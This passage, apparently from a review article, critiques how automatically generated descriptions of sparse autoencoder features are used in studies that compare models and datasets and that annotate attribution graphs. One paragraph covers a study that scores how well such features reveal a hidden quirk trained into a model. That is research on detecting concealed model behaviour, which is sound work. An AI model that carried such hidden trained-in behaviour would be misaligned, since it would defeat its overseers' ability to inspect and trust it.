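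The researchers also use the method to look for concepts on which a model performs badly. A feature described as "Foreign languages, names" had a low score in Qwen3 4B, so they wrote a logic puzzle about two people and ran it ten times with names and ten times without. The model was right in 80% of the runs without names, but in only 30% of the runs with the names Omar and Mahmoud. A difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided). The researchers didn't test English names, so the result may reflect a problem with names in general rather than with foreign names in particular.

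### Comparing models and datasets

*BehaviorBox* checks descriptions before using them. It looks for kinds of words that one language model predicts better than another. The researchers represent each word in a large corpus by its context and the probability each model gives it, then train an SAE with 3,000 features on these data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet decides whether a feature's top words form a coherent group and describes it. In a second round, it keeps the description, replaces it or rejects the feature. The researchers then rewrite slightly inaccurate descriptions and discard features they can't repair. They also remove words that don't fit before recalculating the difference between the models.

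This should remove many plainly wrong descriptions, but not all overly broad ones, since Claude and the researchers see only words that activate the feature. The paper doesn't report how many descriptions they changed, a number that would have given at least a rough error rate.

Repeated features also affect the counts. The comparison of OLMo 2 7B and 13B lists five features on which the smaller model does better. Four of these concern references to original illustrations in HTML files, and their median differences are identical. The larger model does better on eight features, two of which have the same description. Merging the duplicates changes the count from 5 against 8 to 2 against 7, so the larger model's lead grows. The claim that models from different families have the greatest number of distinct differences is less secure, because 14 of the 29 features on which Llama 2 7B does better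 than OLMo 2 7B have descriptions about tabs.

The researchers tested eight of their findings on new text by counting specific strings, such as tabs and commas, in 500 texts written by each of two models. Six of the eight differences were significant in the predicted direction. This check could expose an overly broad description, because a count of all tabs might show no difference if a model favoured tabs only in dialogue.

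Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, include such a check in their method for comparing datasets. They find the 200 features whose frequency differs most, write new descriptions for them because the existing ones may be bad, and have a language model turn these into at most ten hypotheses. A judge then reads every text and counts how often each hypothesis holds. They used this count to find that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than other models. A wrong description can therefore waste a hypothesis or hide a real difference, but it is less likely to create a false one. The check doesn't cover searches, where a feature with the wrong description never appears in the results.

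*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) uses descriptions more directly, to score how well SAEs reveal a hidden quirk that a model was trained to have. A judge uses Neuronpedia's descriptions to decide which of up to 150 top features are relevant to the quirk, and the score is the share that are. The score leaves out features without a description, so it could be too high if those features are relevant less often than the rest, or too low if they are relevant more often.

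### Grouping features in attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows which features contributed to a model's answer and how they influenced one another. People usually sort the features into groups by hand, which can take one to two hours per graph. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had GPT-5 mini describe each feature and then sort the descriptions into groups. GPT-5 mini also received the prompt and the analyzed model's three most likely next tokens as context. An error in a description can put a feature in the wrong group and change the apparent steps of the computation.

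On 15 graphs that people had already annotated, the researchers tested whether a judge could match a group's description to one of its features. When the judge saw descriptions of the features, it succeeded for 80.8% of the automatic groups and 66.6% of the human ones, using the 50 most influential features. When it saw texts that activate the features instead, the automatic groups no longer had an advantage (81.7% against 81.8%). The first test favours groups based on descriptions because it compares descriptions with each other.

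To answer questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the model must first identify an intermediate place, in this case Texas. The method found a group for that place in 97 of 100 graphs. Of the other three, it missed the relevant features in two, and the third had none. Suppressing the groups it found made the correct answer less likely and amplifying them made it more likely, which suggests that the descriptions were good enough here, though places are easy to name. On arithmetic, the descriptions of the groups were too coarse to show the known structure of the computation. Patel and colleagues do not report how many individual descriptions were wrong.

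### How often errors occur and whom they affect

Of these studies, only the regular-expression check gives a share of faulty descriptions. It was about half, but the sample is unknown, so the figure is a poor guide to the share elsewhere. Such errors probably reach published results, given the suspicious gaps in LogicBench and MATH, but those gaps come from tables of selected examples. Searching the benchmarks for 100 randomly chosen "missing" concepts would give an error rate for that analysis.

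None of the studies documents a person harmed by a wrong description. The potential harm depends partly on whether the person reading the description can check it. A benchmark designer who reads about a false gap can search the existing questions before writing new ones, and at worst wastes some work. A student accused of using AI may see only the card with the description, and has no way to test the feature on other texts. The text-detector study measured how its descriptions affect Gemini's rewriting, but not whether they help people judge an accusation correctly.
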